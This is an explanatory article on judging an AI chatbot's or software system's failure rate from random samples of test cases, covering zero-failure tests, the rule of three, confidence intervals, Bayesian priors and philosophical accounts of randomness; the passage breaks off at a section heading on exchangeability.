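# Judging a system's behaviour from random samples of test cases

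## What does it mean to judge a system from a sample of test cases?

Many systems handle more cases than anyone can check. An evaluator can instead draw some cases at random, check those, and infer how high the failure rate could be across the rest. Opinion pollsters, auditors and factory inspectors work this way. Software testers adopted the method in the 1980s, and evaluators of AI systems now use it too. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate and a confidence level, for example that the system fails on at most 1% of cases, with 95% confidence.

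Suppose a company runs a support chatbot and keeps a log of the 100,000 questions that customers asked last month. Before it releases a new version, it wants to know how often that version would give an unacceptable answer. A reviewer needs about five minutes to judge one answer, so judging the whole log would take more than four years of full-time work, while judging 300 answers would take 25 hours. The company therefore runs the new version on 300 of the logged questions and has the reviewer mark each answer as acceptable or not.

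### The parts of a claim

The *population* is the whole set of cases that a claim covers, here last month's customer questions. Test cases come from a *sampling frame*, the list or procedure that gives the evaluator access to the population. The company's frame is its log. A frame can miss part of the population. If the logging software was down for an afternoon, that afternoon's questions belong to the population, but a sample drawn from the log can't include them. For some populations, nobody can have a complete list. In *Sample Surveys*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gives the example of the housewives in their twenties who will live in Detroit next year. A frame can also be a procedure. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) describes a test that generates its questions from a structured description of the subject, and its frame is every question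 that the generator could produce.

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a random-number generator picks 300 line numbers from a complete log of 100,000 questions, each question has a 0.3% chance of selection. The chances may differ from case to case. A company that worries about billing can sample billing questions at twice the rate of the others, as long as it gives each billing question half the weight when it computes the failure rate.

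The definition excludes any sample drawn with unknown probabilities, such as 300 conversations that customers complained about. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured the error such selection can cause, using a set of chatbot conversations in which users had graded every response, so the true averages were known. They drew rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if all responses had been equally likely to be drawn. Larger samples did not remove the error, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

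The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case, the *trial unit*. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, says a trial should be a stretch of operation that someone can judge a success or a failure. For a chatbot, that could be a question or a whole conversation. A conversation of ten questions with one bad answer is one failure in ten trials if each question is a trial, but one failure in one trial if the whole conversation is. The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on a case drawn from the population, so it is undefined until the company has fixed both the population and the unit.

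Simple calculations assume that trials are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The probability of two failures is then the product of their separate probabilities. Three hundred questions drawn one by one from the log are very nearly independent. If the sample is instead thirty conversations of ten questions each, the questions within a conversation are not independent, because a chatbot that misunderstands a customer at the start will often go on misunderstanding.

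If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of the 300 answers, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The 1% is the *tolerance*, written ε, which is the highest failure rate the claim allows. The 95% is the *confidence level*, written 1−δ, and it describes the procedure. If the chatbot failed on more than 1% of the log, fewer than 5 in 100 random samples of this size would contain no failures, so an evaluator who makes such claims only after finding no failures will seldom be misled by a bad system.

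The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated samples, not the probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability would require a judgement, made before the test, of how likely the various failure rates were. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, introduced confidence intervals to avoid such judgements. The evaluator chooses in advance how often the procedure may be wrong, and the guarantee holds whatever the true failure rate is.

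### Why a few hundred cases can be enough

An urn with 100,000 balls can represent the log, with one ball for each question. A ball is red if the chatbot fails on that question and white if it does not. In this example, 5,000 of the balls (5%) are red, but the evaluator does not know this. Someone mixes the balls and draws 300 without looking.

On average, 15 of the 300 balls will be red. In about 95 out of 100 draws, the number will be between 8 and 22, or 2.7% to 7.3% of the sample. A sample with 40 red balls turns up less than once in ten million draws. The sample's red share is usually close to 5% because the great majority of the possible sets of 300 balls have a share close to 5%, and a blind draw is equally likely to pick any set.

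The size of the urn hardly enters into this. For a sample of *n* balls from an urn of *N* balls with red share *p*, the standard deviation of the sample's red share (roughly, its typical distance from *p*) is

√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) × √((*N*−*n*)/(*N*−1)).

Only the second factor contains *N*, and it is close to 1 whenever the urn is much larger than the sample. With 5% red balls and 300 draws, the typical error is 1.05 percentage points for an urn of 1,000 balls, 1.256 for an urn of 100,000 and 1.258 for an urn of 10 million. Drawing a few hundred balls from a large urn barely changes the mix that remains. Even if the first 299 balls drawn from the urn of 100,000 were all red, the chance of red on the last draw would only fall from 5% to 4.7%.

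Deming repeats a more everyday version from the statistician John Tukey. A cupful of beans gives a fairly accurate estimate of the proportion of black beans in a basket, and a cupful would do just as well for a carload, provided the carload is thoroughly mixed. Mixing is the hard part, and survey statisticians do it with random numbers. The company's log is not mixed, so its first 300 lines may all come from one Monday morning when half the customers were asking about the same late delivery.

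### Two sources of chance

Unlike a ball in an urn, which keeps its colour, a chatbot built on a language model may answer the same question well today and badly tomorrow, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. Chance therefore affects both which question the evaluator draws and how the system answers it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up to the total variance.

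Suppose the chatbot always fails on 4,000 of the 100,000 questions, fails half the time on another 2,000, and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate is again 5%. If each answer is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the variance of a single trial is 0.0475. This is the sum of 0.0425 from differences between questions and 0.0050 from varying results on those 2,000 questions. If the company asks each drawn question ten times and averages the results, the 0.0050 shrinks to 0.0005. The 0.0425 stays the same, and only drawing more questions will reduce its effect on the estimate.

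A company that runs the same 300 questions several times and reports the spread between runs has therefore measured only the prediction noise. Wang criticises published evaluations for doing this. The relative size of prediction noise depends on the purpose of the test. When Wang compared pairs of models on identical questions, prediction noise was typically the larger part, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models and those shared difficulties cancel out of the comparison.

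The first source of chance remains even when a system always gives the same answer to the same input. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about conventional software. A program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it. Its failures in use are still unpredictable, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which untried inputs would cause a failure.

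### A list or a process

So far the population has been a finished list. If the company cares only about last month's log, it could in principle test all 100,000 questions, leaving no uncertainty from sampling. Kawano and colleagues likewise treat the conversations that an AI system handled during a set period as a finite population with a fixed true average, which the sample estimates.

Usually, though, the company wants to know about next month's questions, so the population is the process that produces them. Questions that nobody has asked yet can't be randomly sampled. The log is only a sample of what the process can produce, so even testing every question in it leaves uncertainty about the process. The inference also assumes that the process will continue as it did while the log was being recorded, which an inference about the list did not require.

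For AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same division between benchmark accuracy, the performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On one set of science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, as expected. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer asking which of two models is better may get a different answer depending on which accuracy the evaluator meant.

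### Where the method comes from

The first theorem of this kind was Jacob Bernoulli's, published in 1713, after his death. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) recounts that Bernoulli considered repeated draws from a collection of "fertile" and "sterile" items and calculated how many draws would bring the observed share within a set distance of the true share, with a set degree of certainty. He wanted to estimate unknown shares. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Reasoning from Samples*, made sampling the model for all induction, which he described as reasoning from a random sample to the whole lot by a method that is right on average in the long run. He counted thirty throws of a die as an approximately random sample of all its throws, so his account covered processes as well as lists. In the 1920s, survey statisticians still considered random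 sampling roughly equal in merit to purposive selection, in which an expert picks groups that seem to match the whole. Neyman's 1934 paper argued against treating the two as equals, and *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) credits it with laying the theoretical foundations of the approach that has dominated official statistics ever since. Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM and John Musa and colleagues at AT&T applied random sampling to software. According to *Cleanroom Software Certification*, they drew on industries that certify products by testing random samples under conditions of normal use. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) reported that developers could deliver programs with certified statistics of their reliability.

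### Hunting for failures and proving their absence

The IBM method, called Cleanroom, disturbed many programmers because most testing has a different aim. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects to repair, from operational testing, which uses inputs as they would arrive in real use. A debug tester would give the chatbot questions that mix two languages or demand a refund for an order that never existed. If the chatbot answers 60 of 300 such questions badly, the company has 60 failures to investigate, but it still doesn't know whether its customers get a bad answer once in ten questions or once in ten thousand.

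The number of defects found is a poor guide to the failure rate, even after those defects are repaired. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of field data by E. N. Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he studied would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such faults barely changes the failure rate. Operational testing, which samples randomly from real use, tends to expose faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. But in simple mathematical models of testing and repair, Frankl and colleagues found that hunting for defects produced the more reliable program in some cases and operational testing did in others.

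A third aim is to prove that a system never fails, which sampling cannot do. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* (1969) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A year later, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, he called random sampling hopelessly inadequate because it covers only a negligible fraction of the possible cases. He was right about absence, since if the chatbot fails on exactly ten of the 100,000 questions, a random sample of 300 will miss all ten about 97% of the time. But a sample that covers a tiny fraction of the cases can still support a claim about the failure rate, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many cases are sampled and hardly at all on how many are left out.

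Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason from a program's internal structure to its behaviour on every input. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems and acknowledges that its guarantee is weaker than a proof. Formal verification proves properties of a neural network with certainty, whereas the certificate always leaves a small, stated probability that the true failure rate is higher than the certified one.

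A low failure rate does not make any particular case safe. A rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad answers in the log, and all of them could concern a single product. A customer who owns that product might then get a bad answer every time, and the company's claim would still be true. Deming lists among the real disadvantages of sampling that it gives no detailed information about every individual and that its errors can be large in small subgroups. If questions about the product make up 1% of the log, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The rate also gives every failure the same weight, so a misspelt street name counts as much as advice to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Frankl and colleagues leave consequences out of their measure for simplicity, but note that an evaluator could apply it separately to failures of a given severity. For the chatbot, that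 would mean measuring the rate of dangerous answers separately and setting a much lower limit for it.

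## How many test cases does a claim about the error rate need?

The company sampled 300 questions, found no bad answers, and claimed with 95% confidence that its chatbot's failure rate is at most 1%. A short calculation shows why this claim needs 300 questions, and which changes to it would require only a few more questions and which would require many more.

### Passing with no failures

Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is exactly 1%, so it answers a randomly drawn question acceptably with probability 0.99. Because the draws are independent, it answers all *n* questions acceptably with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 questions, 13% for 200 and just under 5% for 299. A chatbot with a higher failure rate is even less likely to answer them all acceptably. If the company makes its claim only after 299 or more answers without a failure, a chatbot that fails more than 1% of the time will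 meet that standard at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning works for any tolerance ε and any permitted chance of error δ. A system with failure rate ε passes *n* independent cases with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the evaluator wants this to be no more than δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − ε) turns the inequality round:

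*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε (for 1% it is 0.01005), which leaves a formula simple enough to use without a computer:

*n* ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

Statisticians call this a *zero-failure test*, because a single failure is enough to fail it. The exact formula gives these sample sizes:

| Tolerance (ε) | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
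| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The reviewer would need more than six weeks of full-time work for 2,995 questions and more than a year for 29,956.

Halving the tolerance doubles the number of cases needed, because the tolerance is in the denominator, so a tolerance of 0.5% takes 598 cases. The chance of error is inside a logarithm, so cutting it to a tenth adds only ln(10)/ε, or about 2.3/ε, cases. At a tolerance of 1%, going from 95% to 99.5% confidence takes 229 more cases. A company that can review 3,000 cases could claim a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. It could instead claim a rate of at most 1% with less than one chance in a trillion of error, but hardly anyone needs that much confidence in so loose a limit.

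As with the urn, the length of the log hardly matters unless the log is short. For a log of 1,000 questions, about 240 cases would be enough instead of 299.

Independence between test cases matters much more. Thirty questions asked ten times each do not count as 300 independent cases. Variants of one question are not fully independent either. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 100 mathematics problems from only 10 templates and found that the standard deviation of a model's score was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 with 100 templates.

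### The rule of three

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, or about 3, so after *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers have used this *rule of three* for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or a complication, but only for samples of more than 30. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 9.5%. For 10 patients, they give 30% and 26%.

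The best-known account is by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, from 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to one of its examples, a new contrast agent that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients in the first report on the new agent had the reaction, but the upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, with 95% confidence, that the new agent is no worse.

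Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same arithmetic for safety benchmarks, where a failure is a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1%, testing it on 299 prompts keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for that. A tolerance of one in a million would require about three million prompts, more than 5,700 times as many as AdvBench has. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are big enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The conclusion about common harms assumes that the prompts are approximately independent trials, and a large benchmark can violate that assumption as easily as a small one.

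### When some cases fail

A zero-failure test often rejects systems that meet the tolerance. Suppose the company sets a tolerance of 0.1% and tests 2,995 questions. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the company tolerates, will pass only 22% of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.01% will fail about one time in four. A single bad answer in 2,995 is also informative, and the evaluator needs a way to calculate a limit on the failure rate from it.

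Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. If *k* of the *n* cases fail, the upper limit is the failure rate *p* at which a result this good or better, meaning *k* or fewer failures, would have a probability of exactly δ. Written out with the binomial formula, which gives the probability of each number of failures, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*,

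where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases fail. With no failures, only the first term is left, and the equation is the zero-failure formula again. For the company's 300 questions, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.99% with no failures, 1.57% with one, 2.08% with two and 2.56% with three. Three failures in 300 are a failure share of 1%, so the limit is about two and a half times the share that the reviewer saw.

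To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the true failure rate is 2%. The calculated limit is wrong if it is below 2%. This happens only when the number of failures is so low that a system with a 2% rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that many or fewer. Together, all such counts have a probability of less than 5%, so the limit is wrong less than 5% of the time. The same argument works for any true rate. Statisticians call the method *exact* because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of an approximation.

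An evaluator can also use the equation to plan a test, by deciding how many failures to allow and then solving for *n*. With a tolerance of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the figures are:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |

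All three tests give the same protection against passing a bad chatbot, but the longer ones are less likely to reject a good one. A company that expects its new version to fail once in 10,000 questions might well run 4,742 cases, because the shorter test would reject such a version a quarter of the time. The company has to choose its test before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, a bad chatbot gets a second chance to pass, and the total chance of passing one rises above 5%.

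Published limits also differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval has a lower and an upper limit, each with a 2.5% chance of error. With no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, which for 300 cases is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided limit. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided form to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They want the lower limit too, since it shows the least dangerous the model is likely to be. In one of their examples, the model produced no harmful responses at a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its choice of words, so the lower limit was zero and therefore uninformative. At a higher temperature it produced four. Because all the cases are responses to a single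 prompt, the limits do not apply to other prompts. An evaluator who only wants to show that a failure rate is low can use the one-sided form, and should report having done so.

### Estimating a rate takes more cases than limiting it

The company might instead want to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point either way. ε now stands for the permitted error of the estimate.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a sample size that is always sufficient. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true average by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *n* gives

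*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

which is about 18,400 cases for an error of one point at 95% confidence. The other common method treats the sample's failure share as a draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve. About 95% of draws from a bell curve lie within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and the standard deviation of the failure share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting 1.96 of these equal to ε gives

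*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / ε².

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, and for that worst case the formula gives about 9,600 cases. Hoeffding's figure is almost twice as large because the inequality is guaranteed to hold for every sample size and every pattern of scores, including partial marks, whereas the normal figure is an approximation.

Both formulas have ε² in the denominator, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many cases. To estimate the error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need about 960,000 questions by the normal formula, compared with the 2,995 needed to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

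The number of failures varies less from sample to sample when the failure rate *p* is low, which helps the zero-failure test. In 300 questions, the standard deviation of that number is 8.7 if *p* is one half and 1.7 if *p* is 1%. When *p* is about as small as the tolerance ε, *p*(1 − *p*) is roughly ε, so the normal formula gives a sample size of a constant times ε/ε², or a constant divided by ε. A company that already knew its failure rate was near 5% could estimate it to within one percentage point with about 1,800 questions instead of 9,600.

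Hoeffding's inequality does not use this. Its one-sided version, applied to 300 questions without a failure, gives an upper limit of 7.1%, whereas the exact limit is 0.99%. When each answer is either acceptable or not, an evaluator who uses Hoeffding's inequality to certify a low failure rate wastes most of the evidence.

### Comparing two versions

If the old and the new chatbot each answer 299 questions without a failure, the upper limit on both failure rates is 1%, but one could still fail ten times as often as the other. To find out which is better, the company needs to see enough failures to tell the two rates apart. Chance affects both results, so when the versions answer separate samples, the variance of the difference between their measured failure rates is the sum of the two variances.

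Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. With a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*, it is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on one question. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of questions and the new one on 1%. If each version gets its own sample, *V* is 0.0196 + 0.0099, and the company needs about 2,300 questions for each.

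It can use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. In the most favourable case, the new version fails only on questions that the old one also gets wrong. The two then differ on 1% of questions, *V* falls to 0.0099, and about 780 questions are enough. These figures are rough, because the normal approximation is not very accurate when the versions differ on only a handful of questions. In Miller's example, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions.

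Asking each question several times helps if the answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Many pairs of models differ by less than 7.5 points, so a benchmark of this size may be unable to rank them.

### Intervals on small samples

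When Miller wrote, most reports of language-model benchmarks gave a score without its uncertainty. Miller recommended adding a standard error from the normal approximation, which for right-or-wrong answers is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share the model got right. The 95% interval is then *s* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula uses the observed share rather than the assumed rate in the planning formula above, so it can understate the uncertainty. If the chatbot answers all 300 questions acceptably, *s* is 1, the standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which, read literally, means that the chatbot never fails.

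Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how many intervals contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals with a stated confidence of 95% contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%. Medical researchers knew about the zero-width problem long before. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned that the usual approximations cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events.

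The 92.5% is an average over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the real confidence level is far lower for a system that seldom fails. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a failure. The normal interval then contains only zero and misses the true failure rate, so its real confidence level is about 63%.

The *bootstrap*, another popular method, has the same weakness. It draws new samples, with repeats, from the cases already tested and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the original sample contains no failures, the new samples contain none either, and the interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks in general. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bootstrap method for approving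 AI products in industry. The method computes an index by dividing the system's margin over the required score by the distance from its average score to the end of the interval. If the system gets every test case right, that distance is zero and the index is undefined.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first, Wilson's interval from 1927, also relies on the bell curve, but it computes the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of from the observed share. A candidate rate stays in the interval if the observed share is within 1.96 of its standard errors. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely and updates it with the test results. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval safe but usually wider than necessary. For samples without a failure, the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals are:

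| Method | 20 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 16.1% | 3.70% | 1.26% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 16.1% | 3.59% | 1.22% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 16.8% | 3.62% | 1.22% |

The last three methods hardly differ here, and using any of them matters far more than which one is used. For a safety claim, though, the exact method has an advantage. Wilson's interval, unlike the exact one, can fall short of its stated confidence at particular failure rates, and an average over many simulated models does not show this. After 300 answers without a failure, Wilson's one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.89%. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.9% answers 300 questions without a failure 6.6% of the time, so for that chatbot the limit is wrong more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.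 The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues do not settle how the methods compare for rare failures, because the lowest failure rate they examined separately was 5%.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure and not the particular chatbot, so the probability that an approved chatbot meets the claim can be much lower than 95%.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 versions of its chatbot, each on 300 fresh questions, and approves those without a failure. Unknown to the company, 900 of the versions have a failure rate of 1.1% and 100 have a rate of 0.1%. A version with a rate of 1.1% passes 3.6% of the time, so about 33 of the 900 are approved. A version with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, so about 74 of the 100 are approved. The test's guarantee holds, since only 33 of the 1,000 versions were wrongly approved. But those 33 are among only 107 approved versions, so the probability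 that an approved version satisfies the claim is only about 69%.

The company could calculate the 69% if it knew the mix of good and bad versions. It usually has one version and no such knowledge, and a Bayesian calculation fills the gap with an assumption, the *prior*. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so *n* cases without a failure multiply the weight of each rate by that amount. The share of the remaining weight that lies above ε is

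∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*, divided by ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*.

The first integral equals (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1) and the second equals 1/(*n* + 1). The probability that the failure rate exceeds ε is therefore

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability that a chatbot is over the limit after passing every question is given by the zero-failure formula with one more case. For 300 questions and a tolerance of 1%, a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 4.90% chance of passing, and the probability that the company's chatbot is over the limit, given that it passed, is 4.86%. With this prior, the company can therefore say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is at most 1%.

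The numbers agree because of the uniform prior, which is a strange description of a commercial chatbot. Winkler and colleagues point out that it puts half of its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would have believed about the contrast agent. Statisticians also commonly express ignorance with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. After 300 questions without a failure, it gives a 95% limit of 0.64% instead of 0.99%. The two limits would be nearly the same if the sample contained many failures. An evaluator with evidence about similar systems can use that to set the prior instead, which may change the limit much more.

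An upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. With the uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 300 questions without a failure is 1/302, or 0.33%, a third of the limit. When doctors report a side effect after a drug goes on sale that no patient had in the trials, drug companies nevertheless use 3/*n* to assign it a frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits exaggerates the risk further, because each limit is already pessimistic.

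A pessimistic estimate of a test's false-positive rate can lead to an optimistic estimate of the probability that a patient is ill. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gives false positives. By the rule of three, that rate is at most 3 in 13,000. Treating this limit as the actual rate gave a probability below 2% that she was ill, while the researchers' best estimate of the rate gave about 5%.

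## What makes a sample random, and why does it depend on what the evaluator knows?

The company's 1% limit depends on the company having drawn its 300 questions at random. Suppose a careless tester copies the first 300 lines of the log, which all come from the Monday morning of the late delivery. A colleague uses a random-number generator, which happens to pick the same 300 lines. Both have the same questions and answers, so it is not obvious that one sample can be random and the other not. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about such cases because some think randomness depends on how the sample was selected and others think it depends on what the evaluator knows.

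### Randomness as a property of the draw

In *Reasoning from Samples*, Peirce called a sample random if the method of drawing it would, in the long run, select every individual equally often. By this definition, the colleague's sample is random and the tester's is not, because someone who always copies the top of the log will never reach line 50,000.

The calculations in the previous section need a slightly stronger definition. They assume that every possible *set* of 300 questions has the same chance of selection, which statisticians call simple random sampling. Suppose a program instead picks a random line and takes the 300 consecutive questions that start there, returning to the top if it reaches the end of the log. Over many runs it would take every question equally often, but each sample would cover only about two hours of one day. If the chatbot failed on every question on three days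 of the month, about 10% of the log, the program's sample would contain none of the failures nearly nine times out of ten.

Survey statisticians since Neyman have built on this idea. They treat the outcome for each member of the population as fixed and get all their probabilities from the draw, by working out how the estimate would vary over all the samples the procedure could have produced, so they need no theory about customers or chatbots. Deliberately matching a sample to the population can be relied on only for the features that someone thought to match. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, describes a survey that Neyman used as a warning. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages almost exactly matched the national ones on seven important variables, but the sample differed substantially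 from the country on other important variables.

No real procedure is perfectly random, but Peirce thought that approximate randomness was enough, as Mayo explains in *The Supernal Powers Withhold Their Hands And Let Me Alone*. He found that if part of a population were twice as likely to enter the sample as the rest, this would weaken the conclusion but not necessarily destroy it. If the questions that the chatbot gets wrong were half as likely to enter the sample as the others, 300 acceptable answers would support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. Peirce also recommended selecting a second sample by a different method, which would probably err in a different way. If both samples gave nearly the same result, it was probably close to the truth.

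### Randomness relative to what is known

From 1961 onwards, the philosopher Henry Kyburg developed a theory in which randomness depends on a body of knowledge. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the example of ball number 18, which is in a room where half the balls are black. Someone who knows only this should give it a 50% probability of being black. Someone who also knows that it is in an urn where 80% of the balls are black should say 80%, because the urn's balls are a subset of the room's.

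In this theory, a case is a random member of a class, with respect to some property, if the evaluator knows nothing about it that places it in a narrower class where the property has a different known frequency. Even if nobody has drawn ball 18, it is a random member of the room's balls for a person who has not heard about the urn, but not for a person who has.

The same rule applies to a whole sample. The wider class is now every possible set of 300 questions from the log, and the property is having a share of failures close to the log's. Almost all such sets have this property, so an evaluator who knows nothing else about the sample can be nearly certain that it does too. A colleague may know that the questions all come from one morning, and that samples from a single morning have often been misleading. For that colleague, the sample belongs to a narrower class in which the property is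 known to be less common.

Knowing how someone selected a case can matter in the same way. In another of Kyburg's examples, a room contains 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns each hold four black balls and one white one, and a tenth urn holds the other 55 balls, 14 of them black. A person who picks an urn at random and then a ball from it will get a black ball about 74.5% of the time, although only half the balls are black. Similarly, a company that picks a conversation at random and then one question from it will draw a larger share of its questions from short conversations than the log contains.

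The rule does not always give an answer. Suppose 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, and someone is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither class contains the other, so without a figure for Republican Quakers the rule does not determine whether to use 90% or 20%. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013) acknowledge in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* that such conflicts have been a problem for evidential probability, and propose a way to draw stronger conclusions from them.

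A more serious difficulty for testing arises when the evaluator knows of a narrower class but has no statistics about it. The careless tester knows that the 300 questions come from the top of the log but has never compared the top with the rest, and so knows only that between 0% and 100% of such samples match the log. Under Kyburg's rule, the tester may ignore this range, because it is less precise than the figure for the wider class, and treat the sample as random. In *Kyburg on Random Designators* (2022), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which is to use the chances that apply to the most specific description known to be true of the trial. If Levi tosses a coin in room 728 of Philosophy Hall, the relevant chance is that of heads when Levi tosses that coin in that room. By this standard, the tester would need to know how often samples from the top of the log are misleading.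 A colleague who uses a random-number generator does know how often samples drawn that way are misleading, because the chances follow from how the procedure works.

### Exchangeability

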